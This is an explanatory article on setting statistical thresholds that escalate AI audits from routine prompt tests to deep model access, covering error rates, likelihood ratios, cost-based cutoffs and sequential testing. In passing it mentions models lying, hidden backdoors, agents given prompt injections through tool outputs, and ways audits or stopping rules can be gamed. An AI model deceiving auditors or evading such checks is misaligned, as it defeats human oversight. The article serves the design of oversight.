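# Statistical triggers for escalating AI audits from routine tests to deep access

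## What an audit trigger decides and how its errors are counted

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, and often of the company behind it, by people who did not build the system. Auditors check whether the system behaves as its developer claims and whether it meets outside safety standards. In the shallowest audits, an auditor sends the model a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers, which requires little more than an account with the developer. In the deepest, a team spends months or years with the model's internals, the company's records and its staff.

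A regulator that oversees hundreds of models cannot examine them all in depth, but it can audit them in two stages. Every model takes the same routine tests, and a rule fixed in advance, called the trigger, determines which results lead to deep access. Moving from the first stage to the second is called escalation. Medicine has long used two-stage testing. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (Trevethan, 2017) contrasts diagnostic tests, which doctors treat as definitive, with screening tests, which are cheaper, less invasive and well known to be imperfect. An audit trigger is a screening test for models. A positive result means that a model should be examined more closely, not that it has been shown to be dangerous.

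### What each level of access shows

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an auditor can query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written-out reasoning. Grey-box access adds log-probabilities (the odds the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment), some activations (the numbers that pass through the network), and the ability to fine-tune the model on the auditor's own data. With white-box access, the auditor can see all activations and gradients and retrain the model towards any objective. Separately from the level of access, a developer can disclose more or less detail about the model's training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safeguards.

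Definitions of "grey-box" vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term only for what a business holds when it deploys someone else's model, such as logs, system prompts and records of tool calls, but not the model's internals. Under either definition, an outside regulator typically starts with black-box access. The categories also overlap in practice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred commercial models, return log-probabilities to any customer who requests them.

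Researchers dispute how much black-box tests can reveal on their own, and the answer seems to depend on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to play the auditor and varied what each one received from the target model. One task was to catch a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to some other input. The simulated auditor scored about 0.50 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) when it received only the model's final predictions, however many queries it made. It did better when it also received the model's raw scores and activations. Another task was to spot lies told by four large language models. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one layer of activations scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no activations (0.90). Even with activations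 from every layer, the score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on new kinds.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates, with what it calls very high uncertainty, that an audit of a few weeks to a few months through a developer's programming interface costs $300,000 to $600,000. A longer audit with grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews might cost $1 million or more, and continuous white-box oversight might cost several million a year.

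Developers also have reasons to resist. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and a leaked account of how an auditor got past the safeguards would help attackers. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills to staff the strong auditing regimes that legislators have proposed. Brundage and colleagues point out that many people with those skills own shares in the companies that need auditing.

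### Counting the errors

Every worked example uses the same invented screening programme. A regulator screens 500 models a year and can afford 20 deep audits. At $1 million each, 20 audits would cost $20 million and auditing all 500 models would cost $500 million. Each model takes 40 routine tests of 500 prompts. A sound model fails 1% of prompts, or about 5 per test. A flawed model fails 3% of prompts, or about 15, on one of the 40 tests and matches a sound model on the other 39. Nobody knows beforehand which test is affected. The examples assume either that 5 of the 500 models are flawed or that 1 model in 1,000 is flawed, which means the regulator meets one every two years on average.

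Take the version with five flawed models and suppose that some trigger produced these counts in a year:

| | Flawed models | Sound models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated to deep access | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Not escalated | 1 | 479 | 480 |
| Total | 5 | 495 | 500 |

The four inner cells are the four things that can happen. The trigger caught four flawed models and missed one. It raised 16 false alarms and correctly passed 479 sound models. Four rates summarise the table, and they differ mainly in what goes underneath the fraction:

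- The false-positive rate is the share of sound models that the trigger escalates: 16 of 495, or 3.2%. Medical writers usually quote its complement, specificity, here 96.8%.
- Sensitivity, which statisticians also call power, is the share of flawed models that the trigger escalates: 4 of 5, or 80%.
- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all screened models that have the flaw: 5 of 500, or 1%.
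- Positive predictive value is the share of escalated models that are in fact flawed: 4 of 20, or 20%.

People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. Both have the same numerator, the 4 flawed models the trigger caught, but sensitivity divides it by the number of models with a flaw, while predictive value divides it by the number of models the trigger flagged. Trevethan compares the mistake to reasoning that, since dogs have four legs, an animal with four legs is probably a dog. One of his medical examples is a screening test for shoulder pain with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 7%. It flagged nearly everybody, and only 15% of the people it flagged had the condition.

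Predictive values also change with a condition's prevalence, while sensitivity and specificity are generally considered stable for a given test, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*. Trevethan treats none of these figures as a fixed property of a test, because they depend on how strict the cutoff is and on the sample used to measure them. Trevethan's view is safer for an audit trigger, since a sensitivity measured on last year's models may not hold for this year's.

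The regulator must also choose how much weight to give each type of error. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), a paper on spotting silent updates to commercial models, adds the probability of a false alarm to the probability of a miss and tries to make the sum small. This treats a one-point increase in either as equally bad. In the invented programme, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point triggers about five unnecessary deep audits a year, a quarter of the budget, while raising sensitivity by one point catches one more flawed model every 20 years. The regulator might still accept more false positives in exchange for sensitivity if a missed flaw could be catastrophic, but it should know how many audits that would use.

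A working regulator would never see the whole table. Deep audits fill in the top row, but the bottom row stays blank because nobody has looked closely at the 480 models that passed, so the regulator can't calculate sensitivity. Even the top row is only as accurate as the deep audits. Brundage and colleagues think a months-long audit with grey-box access would still miss undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud.

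Researchers get around the blank row by planting flaws, so they know the right answers in advance. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model examined medical risk calculators without seeing inside them. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, a sensitivity of 96%. It also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. Some of those reports may have described real quirks that nobody had planted, since in 6 of the runs the first problem listed passed the study's own check. But escalating whenever the auditor reports a problem would be useless as a trigger, because at that rate it would send more than 430 of the regulator's 495 sound models to deep audit.

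### What a trigger can look for

The flaw in the invented programme is a raised failure rate, which is the simplest kind to detect. The auditor counts failures on a test and compares the count with what a sound model would produce. Chance is the only obstacle, and more prompts reduce its effect. Access to the model's internals adds little here, because the auditor can calculate an average of outputs from the outputs alone. When Goyal and colleagues had simulated auditors estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, extra queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimate far more than extra access did. However, averaging over all the tests can hide a flaw that appears in only one. Over all 40 tests, a sound model should fail about 200 of 20,000 prompts and a flawed one about 210. That difference is far too small to notice,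 although the flaw triples the failure rate on the test where it appears.

A trigger can also look for change since the last audit. The auditor compares two samples taken from the same service at different times, and doesn't have to decide what failure rate is acceptable. The null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough, is that both samples came from the same model. Chauvin and colleagues built a test that sends the single letter "x", requests one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, and records the log-probabilities. These vary between requests even when the model hasn't changed, so the test averages them over repeated requests and measures the gap between the old and new averages. It then pools all the replies, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a gap at least as large as the real one. If that almost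 never happens, the model has probably changed. Checking one endpoint every hour costs about 14 cents a year.

For live monitoring of 189 endpoints over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues used the size of the gap itself, flagging a change only when it was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They still found 37 suspected changes. Nobody outside the companies knows how many were real. Of the four providers whose responses the paper describes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. Even a real change need not be a flaw, since new hardware can shift the numbers just as new training can. Missing a flaw that was there from the start matters more for safety. A test for change will pass a model that failed 3% of prompts at its first audit and still fails 3% today. Chauvin and colleagues therefore propose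 their method as a cheap first check, with alerts leading to fuller investigations.

The hardest target is a hidden behaviour that a model shows so rarely, or under such specific conditions, that ordinary testing will probably miss it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When they took only each model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 64%, a difference between the two models that the single-answer test did not reveal.

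Routine tests can easily miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour has probability p on each prompt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n prompts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 prompts, a 500-prompt test has about a 5% chance of catching it. A 95% chance would take roughly 30,000 prompts. But a service that handles a million such prompts a day would produce the behaviour about 100 times daily.

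Two methods need fewer samples than brute force. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to bring out the behaviour. They then use how the largest of those probabilities grows with the number of queries to forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times as many. Angell and colleagues push the model's activations in a harmful direction, which makes bad answers common. They correct for this by weighting each sampled answer x by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. This lets them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires control of the activations, which an auditor normally gets only after escalation.

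Both methods deal with behaviour that shows up by chance if someone prompts the model often enough. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only on a secret phrase, is harder to find because repeated testing won't reveal it unless the prompts include that phrase. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. A behaviour that is rare within one model's answers also differs from a flaw that few models have. In the 1-in-1,000 version of the invented programme, flawed models are rare, but each one fails 3% of prompts on one test, often enough for the flaw to show up in 500 prompts.

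Any trigger raises more false alarms when a regulator retests models repeatedly, uses many benchmarks in one audit, or screens many models in a year. A sound model that is retested every month has a new chance each month to fail by bad luck. Even with no retesting, 40 tests on each of 500 models yield 20,000 results a year. In the version with five flawed models, only five of those results come from a flawed model on the test where its flaw shows.

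## Setting the threshold for a single test

The simplest trigger uses a single test. A model answers 500 prompts, the auditor counts the failures, and a count at or above a set threshold triggers deep access. In the invented programme, a sound model fails 1% of prompts, and a flawed one fails 3% on the test where its flaw shows. Assume for now that the regulator runs only that test and that every flawed model's flaw shows on it.

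If the prompts are independent and each has the same chance of failure, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each count. The audits column below assumes that 5 of the 500 models are flawed.

| Escalate at | Sound models flagged | Flawed models flagged | Deep audits a year (average) | Likelihood ratio of exactly this count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
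| 8 or more | 13.2% | 98.3% | 70 | 0.29 |
| 9 or more | 6.7% | 96.5% | 38 | 0.88 |
| 10 or more | 3.1% | 93.3% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 11 or more | 1.3% | 88.5% | 11 | 8.2 |
| 12 or more | 0.5% | 81.9% | 7 | 25 |

A threshold of 10 happens to use up the regulator's 20 audits. Lowering it to 8 adds about 50 false alarms a year and catches one more flawed model every four years. Raising it to 12 nearly eliminates false alarms but misses almost a fifth of the flawed models.

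The middle column depends on the assumption that flawed models fail 3% of prompts. If the flaw only doubles the failure rate, to 2%, a threshold of 10 catches 54% of flawed models instead of 93%. The false-positive rate stays at 3.1% because it depends only on the failure rate of sound models.

### Why the likelihood ratio is the right yardstick

The last column of the table shows how many times more probable a count is if the model is flawed than if it is sound. About 4.8% of flawed models fail exactly 10 prompts, compared with 1.8% of sound ones, so the likelihood ratio for 10 failures is 2.7. Nine failures are slightly more likely from a sound model than from a flawed one. Each extra failure roughly triples the ratio.

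Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that escalating the results with the highest likelihood ratios catches at least as many flawed models as any other rule that flags the same share of sound models or a smaller one. This result is called the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

Adding a result to the list that triggers escalation raises the false alarm rate by the share of sound models that produce that result, and raises sensitivity by the share of flawed models that produce it. Adding twelve failures to the list raises sensitivity by 8.3 points and false alarms by 0.3, while adding eight failures raises them by 1.9 and 6.5. A regulator with a fixed limit on false alarms should start with the results that add the most sensitivity per false alarm and stop when it reaches the limit.

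A cutoff on the number of failures follows the Neyman-Pearson lemma because the likelihood ratio rises with every failure. This cutoff is the best rule at its false-positive rate whether flawed models fail 2%, 3% or 10% of prompts, so the auditor can use it without knowing how bad the flaw is. For more complicated results, such as a mixture of scores from different kinds of prompt, there may be no single rule that is best against every flaw. Abraham Wald's sequential test recalculates the likelihood ratio after each observation.

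### Putting a price on each error

The lemma doesn't specify the cutoff. To choose one, the regulator has to decide how serious each kind of error is and estimate how common flawed models are.

Suppose the test result is in. If the regulator escalates, its expected loss is the cost of a false alarm multiplied by the chance, given the result, that the model is sound. If it does not, its expected loss is the cost of a miss multiplied by the chance that the model is flawed. It should escalate when the second loss is larger. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is flawed after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Substituting and rearranging gives the rule:

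escalate when the likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm × chance the model is sound) / (cost of a miss × chance it is flawed)

Both chances on the right are the ones that held before the test.

Suppose a regulator wastes $1 million on each deep audit of a sound model and puts the cost of a missed flaw at $100 million. If 1% of models are flawed, the right-hand side is (1 × 0.99) / (100 × 0.01) = 0.99. The ratio for 9 failures is 0.88, just below that threshold, so the regulator should escalate at 10. If a missed flaw costs $10 million, the right-hand side rises to 9.9 and the regulator should wait for 12 failures. If it costs $1 billion, the regulator should escalate after 8.

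So a hundredfold disagreement about the cost of a miss moves the threshold by only four failures, but it changes the workload from 7 audits a year to 70. The estimate of how many models are flawed matters just as much as the costs. If it is 1 in 1,000, a regulator that prices a miss at $100 million should also wait for 12 failures.

Some escalation rules weight misses against false alarms in a ratio that nobody chose. The work on silent model updates described earlier minimises the sum of the two error rates, which amounts to escalating whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1. If there are 99 sound models for every flawed one, a regulator using this rule would treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be sensible, but the regulator should choose it deliberately.

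*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same rule for deciding whether to release a model. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test. Release then requires a result at least 100 times as probable from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that if an unsafe model gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts and a safe model to 0.5%, a model must answer 915 prompts without a harmful reply to provide that much evidence. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it must answer 92,097.

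### Which claim to presume

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an AI audit as a hypothesis test and compares the null hypothesis to a legal presumption. If the null is "the model complies", the auditor has to prove otherwise, whereas a null of "the model does not comply" puts the burden on the developer. Some election audits use the second arrangement and presume that the reported winner is wrong.

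The choice of which claim to presume matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose the regulator allows a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting whichever claim it presumes. With 500 prompts, the two presumptions lead to different decisions only at 9 failures. The regulator escalates at 10 or more failures if it presumes the model is sound, but clears the model only at 8 or fewer if it presumes a flaw, because 6.7% of flawed models would pass if the cutoff were 9.

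If the test is cut from 500 prompts to 100, a regulator that presumes a model is sound needs to see 4 failures before ordering a deep audit, and it catches only 35% of flawed models. A regulator that presumes a flaw can clear a model only if it fails no prompts, which sends 95% of flawed models to deep audit but also 63% of sound ones. In both cases, the smaller test hurts the side with the burden of proof.

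The choice of null hypothesis affects what developers will hand over. Cen and Alur's example is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023 and requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough historical data to be "statistically significant" but do not specify the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur point out that if auditors presume a tool complies, an employer does best to release as little data as possible. A significance test can also only reject its null hypothesis, not confirm it, so an auditor who presumes compliance can never produce a significant result in favour of a tool that complies.

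The same holds for a trigger. Seven failures mean only that there is too little evidence of a flaw to escalate, not that the model is sound. A regulator that controls the testing and can run unlimited prompts loses little by presuming soundness. When developers limit access, presuming a flaw gives them a reason to grant more.

The two stages of a programme can also use different presumptions. *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier version of Cen and Alur's paper, suggests that statistical audits could find problems that auditors then investigate by requiring more disclosure. The routine tests could presume that a model is sound, and the developer of any model that crosses the threshold would then have to show that it is.

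Setting a threshold is also harder when auditors search for failures instead of running a fixed set of prompts. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) sets up two null hypotheses for this case. The model's null is that no sizeable group of inputs has a score below the required level, so rejecting it shows that the model has a weak spot. The auditor's null is that the auditor's search strategy will find such a group, and rejecting it shows only that this particular search was not going to find one.

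The two hypotheses are opposites only if the search strategy would eventually find any failure that exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that strategies that keep sampling widely while they learn meet this condition. A short search by a weak auditor does not, so a regulator shouldn't count passing one as evidence that a model is sound.

### Three ways to fix the cutoff

Few regulators could defend an exact price for a missed flaw. In practice they can fix one quantity and let the others follow.

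The textbook method is to cap false alarms. The regulator sets a maximum false-positive rate and, within it, catches as many flawed models as possible. In the example test, a 5% cap gives a threshold of 10, and a 1% cap gives a threshold of 12. The regulator can set the threshold by testing only sound models, without knowing what flaws look like, but this method doesn't limit how many flawed models pass. The 1% cap lets 18% of them through, and many more if the flaw is milder than expected.

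The regulator could instead cap the share of flawed models it misses. To miss no more than 5%, it must escalate at 9 failures, which leads to 38 deep audits a year. To miss no more than 1%, it must escalate at 7, which sends nearly a quarter of sound models to deep audit. These calculations require a failure rate for flawed models, which a real regulator would have to guess.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to cap misses without that guess. An AI system makes a stream of decisions, each with a confidence score. An expert reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and spot-checks a small random share of the rest. The threshold moves only when the expert finds an error. An error found in a spot-check probably stands for many others that nobody examined, so the threshold rises sharply and more decisions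 go to review. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If the expert spot-checks 5% and the target is to miss 10% of errors, the upward step is 170 times the downward one. Over time, the upward and downward steps balance when the share of errors that escape review matches the target.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that this works whatever the quality of the confidence scores, but the guarantee is weak when errors are few. The gap between the actual share of misses and the target can be as large as (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where η is the step size and γ is the spot-check rate. With 5% spot-checks, 1/γ alone is 20. A regulator with five flawed models a year would wait 40 years for that term's contribution to the gap to fall to ten percentage points. Spot-checking 5% of the 480 models that pass would also take 24 deep audits, which is more than the budget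 allows.

The experiments suited the method better. In one, GPT-5.4 judged 7,040 model responses to unsafe requests, of which human raters had found 30% unsafe, and the share of unsafe responses that escaped review stayed close to the target. Gibbs and colleagues also offer a version that caps missed errors as a share of all decisions, which works when errors are rare. This would be a weak guarantee for this regulator, because if 1% of models were flawed, the regulator could meet a 1% target without auditing any. Both versions assume that the expert is always right, which is a strong assumption for a deep audit. Even so, a few random spot-checks are worth doing, because they provide the regulator's only direct evidence about models that passed.

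The remaining option is to set the threshold so that audits fill the available review capacity. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) study monitors that watch AI agents for misuse. They argue that operators choose thresholds this way in practice, because the number of cases staff can review fixes the false-positive rate they can tolerate. Here, 5 of the 20 audits would ideally go to flawed models, which leaves 15 for false alarms among the 495 sound models, a rate of 3%. A threshold of 10 failures fits this capacity almost exactly on average, but chance will push the number of audits above 20 in many years. Auditing the 20 models with the most failures instead keeps to the limit every year.

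Capacity is the most realistic starting point for a regulator with a fixed staff. But last year's budget doesn't reflect how dangerous a missed flaw is, so the cost rule is a useful check. Escalating at 10 is right only if a miss costs between about 37 and 113 times as much as a false alarm. A regulator that believes the true figure is 1,000 should escalate at 8, which gives it a specific argument for 70 audits instead of 20.

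To fill its audit capacity, a regulator also needs a test whose scores spread the models out. About nine models a year fail exactly 10 prompts, so moving the threshold from 10 to 11 cuts the workload from 20 audits to 11. No whole-number threshold produces 15 audits, so a regulator with capacity for 15 would have to draw lots among the models tied at 10. The full version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma allows for this kind of lottery.

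Ties at the top of the scale are worse. If 30% of sound models receive the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything flags at least 30% of them. Pramod and colleagues had this problem with monitors, which were language models that rated suspicion from 1 to 10. They tested the monitors on records of agents that had received a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. In the harmless records, the agent had ignored the instruction. One monitor judged the intent of the conversation as a whole, and even its strictest usable threshold flagged 63% of the harmless records, when the limit was 10%. Another monitor, adapted from earlier work, flagged at least 86% at any usable threshold.

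With that many tied cases, drawing lots would be close to picking at random. When the first monitor was instead asked to judge the agent's current action, it caught 99.7% of the harmful records within the 10% budget.

### When the behaviour is too rare for any threshold

The lowest threshold is a single failure. For the behaviour described earlier that appears once in 10,000 prompts, even that is too high, because a 500-prompt test will nearly always produce no failures. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.95, so a regulator that thought a model had a 1% chance of having the behaviour should lower its estimate only to 0.95%. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, far short of the roughly 30,000 needed to detect the behaviour reliably.

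If n prompts all come back clean, the 95% upper bound on how often the behaviour occurs is about 3/n. This comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n clean results when the behaviour occurs at rate p, equal to 5% and solving for p. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 500 clean prompts, the bound is 0.6%, or about 1 in 167. The auditor can report that bound, but it is 60 times the rate in question.

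The bound also covers only prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The test prompts may still be a fair sample of what attackers send, but Kaur's data do not show whether they are.

Seeing a rare behaviour once can be strong evidence, provided that sound models never show it and the scoring is reliable. If the automated judge wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, about 39% of sound models will have at least one apparent failure in 500 prompts. If the trigger is set at one failure, somebody therefore needs to check each apparent failure before it leads to a $1 million audit.

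When the behaviour is more common, a single failure can even be evidence that a model is safe. Kaur compares an unsafe harm rate of 1% with a safe rate of 0.5% on a test of 520 prompts. The unsafe model should fail about five times and the safe one between two and three times. The safe model is therefore about seven times more likely to produce exactly one failure.

A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. Kaur gives an example with made-up rates, in which a red-team campaign (an organised attempt to provoke harmful behaviour) succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts do for a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign also succeeded against 90% of safe models, its result would not help distinguish safe models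 from unsafe ones. The language model that audited clinical risk calculators was almost as uninformative, because it raised alarms about most clean models too. Even if it raised an alarm about every flawed model, the likelihood ratio of an alarm would be only 1.14.

### When prompts repeat each other

The calculations so far treat the results from the 500 prompts as independent. Real tests often contain many variations on a few templates, and a model that fails one variation is more likely to fail another. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

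Suppose the 500 prompts come from 20 templates with 25 variations each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the test gives about as much information as 147 independent prompts. The average number of failures stays the same, but the counts vary more in both directions. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated counts, a threshold of 10 now flags about 13% of sound models instead of 3%, and about 77% of flawed ones instead of 93%. An auditor who ignored the correlation would get about four times as many false alarms as expected.

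Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on two real benchmarks. The first was a set of school maths problems generated from templates. Across repeated samples of 100 problems from 100 different templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With 100 problems from 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation within a template was 0.74, far above the 0.1 in the example.

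The second benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. The correlation between tasks in the same repository was typically only about 0.03, yet 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. The right correction varies a great deal from test to test, so an auditor has to measure it for each one.

A test with only a few sources has too few groups to compare to provide that measurement, but Qiu found that earlier results can provide it. The published results of 10 other AI systems on SWE-bench predicted the extra variation for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Individual systems differed, so the prediction is a planning figure. A regulator that already holds hundreds of models' results on the same test could estimate the correlation from those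 and set the threshold accordingly.

Sampling several responses to each prompt creates the same problem. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that are risky, between 0.3% and 3.1%, but not how often a user would receive a harmful response.

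Having an automated judge score the same answer repeatedly also doesn't help much. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same language model were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings. For the judge whose ratings were most correlated, doubling the number of ratings from ten to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123. An auditor with money for more queries should spend it on new prompts from new sources.

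## Testing the same model again and again

If a regulator tests problem-free models every month, and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 46% of the models (1 − 0.95^12) will set off at least one false alarm within a year.

This example again assumes that the regulator in the invented programme uses a single test of 500 prompts and that every flaw shows on it. The threshold of 10 failures flags 3.1% of sound models. If the regulator repeated the test every month with fresh prompts, it would flag about 31% of sound models at least once a year, leading to around 155 unnecessary deep audits instead of the 15 from testing once. Raising the threshold to 13 lowers the yearly rate of false flags to 2.3%. Each test then catches only 74% of flawed models instead of 93%, but a flawed model missed in January is tested again in February, and the two tests together catch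 93%.

These figures depend on fresh prompts. If the auditor reuses the same 500 prompts on an unchanged model, the results will mostly repeat, so false alarms will accumulate more slowly and any flaws missed the first time will stay missed.

### Peeking at one growing sample

An auditor can also check a single test repeatedly as the results come in. Suppose the auditor calculates a p-value every evening from all the results so far and escalates as soon as it drops below 5%. The p-value is the chance that a sound model would do at least this badly. With a standard two-sided test, ten evenly spaced checks produce a false alarm about 19% of the time, compared with 40% for ten independent tests. The rate is lower because successive checks share most of their data, so they tend to agree.

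The false-positive rate climbs more slowly than with independent tests, but it keeps climbing. Each time the sample doubles, half the data are new, so the test has nearly a fresh chance to cross the threshold. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh point out in *Always Valid Inference* (2015) that an experimenter who stops the first time the p-value falls below the threshold has a false-positive rate of 100%, given unlimited data. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running total strays from its expected value. Measured in standard deviations, the largest excursions after n observations are about √(2 ln ln n), which eventually exceeds any fixed cutoff.

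That expression grows extremely slowly, from about 2.3 at a million observations to 2.6 at a trillion. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who joked that a researcher could cheat by stopping at a convenient moment and claiming to have a train to catch. Good considered the problem theoretical because the growth is so slow. He was right that nobody will wait for the guaranteed rejection, but the error rate becomes far too high long before then. In a study of online experiments, Johari and colleagues found that it can more than double within 10,000 observations, a common sample size in that field.

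A single extra look raises the false-positive rate only slightly. An auditor who has the option of adding one prompt to a 500-prompt test raises a 5% rate to about 5.2%, according to the formula in *One optional observation inflates α by 100/√n per cent* (2007).

Peeking can also clear models that should not pass. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, study updates that a developer promises will affect a model's behaviour only in a stated area. An update passes if the auditor can show that it changed no more than, say, 2% of the model's decisions outside that area. In a simulation, they recalculated a standard 95% confidence bound after every five samples and passed the update as soon as the bound fell below 2%. This passed 33% of updates exactly at the 2% limit, instead of the intended 5%. A developer who runs the tests and chooses when to stop could exploit this without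 falsifying anything.

### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald devised a test that lets an auditor evaluate the evidence after every observation. The auditor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each result. If a sound model fails 1% of prompts and a flawed one 3%, each failure multiplies the score by 3, and each pass multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The auditor escalates if the score reaches an upper bound, clears the model if it reaches a lower bound, and otherwise sends another prompt.

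The bounds come from the two error rates the regulator will accept. With a target of 5% false alarms and 10% misses, they are:

upper bound = (1 − miss rate) / false-positive rate = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18

lower bound = miss rate / (1 − false-positive rate) = 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.105

The upper bound holds because the score is the likelihood ratio of all the results so far. If 90% of flawed models reach a score of 18, at most 5% (90%/18) of sound models can reach it.

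If the model fails the first three prompts, its score reaches 27 and it goes to deep audit. With no failures, the score falls to 0.105 after 111 passes, and the auditor clears the model. Each failure adds about 54 to the number of passes needed for clearance.

| Failures so far | Escalate if the model has passed no more than | Clear once the model has passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 111 |
| 1 | – | 165 |
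| 2 | – | 218 |
| 3 | 19 | 272 |
| 4 | 73 | 326 |
| 5 | 127 | 380 |

On average this test takes a little over 200 prompts for either kind of model, while a test of fixed length needs nearly 400 to meet the same two targets. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates can have a lower average, whether the model is sound or flawed. The actual false-positive rate is about 3%, below the 5% target, because a failure triples the score and usually carries it well past 18.

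Saving 200 automated prompts is worth very little next to a $1 million deep audit. The saving matters more when experts have to grade each answer, or when each observation is an expensive or harmful real-world event. Some election audits and vaccine-safety programmes use sequential tests for this reason.

Wald's test depends on the two failure rates the auditor picks. The score rises on average only if the model fails more than about 1.8% of prompts. A model that fails 1.5% will usually be cleared, even though it fails 50% more often than a sound one. A model that fails 2% is about equally likely to be cleared or escalated.

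### Planning a fixed number of looks

When results arrive in batches, or a committee can meet only a few times a year, auditors can use a group-sequential design, which fixes the number of analyses in advance and divides the total allowed error rate among them. Medical researchers developed these designs so they could stop a clinical trial early if a treatment was clearly working or clearly useless.

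The designs differ in how they divide the allowed false-positive rate among the looks. Stuart Pocock's 1977 design uses the same cutoff at every look. For five looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, that cutoff is a p-value of about 1.6%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 design is very strict early and relaxes later. The first of five looks requires a p-value of about 0.0005% and the last requires about 4%, so a test that runs to the full sample loses very little sensitivity.

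The invented programme could add one early check after 250 prompts and escalate if the model has failed 8 or more. Only 0.4% of sound models would reach that threshold, so the overall false-positive rate would rise from 3.1% to at most 3.5%. But the check would catch 48% of flawed models with half the usual number of prompts.

A regulator that uses such a design has to keep to the plan. Later versions of the design allow the timing of the looks to vary, as long as it doesn't depend on the results. If a worrying news story prompts the regulator to look at the data again after the last planned look, the 5% guarantee no longer applies to the decision.

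### Betting against the null hypothesis

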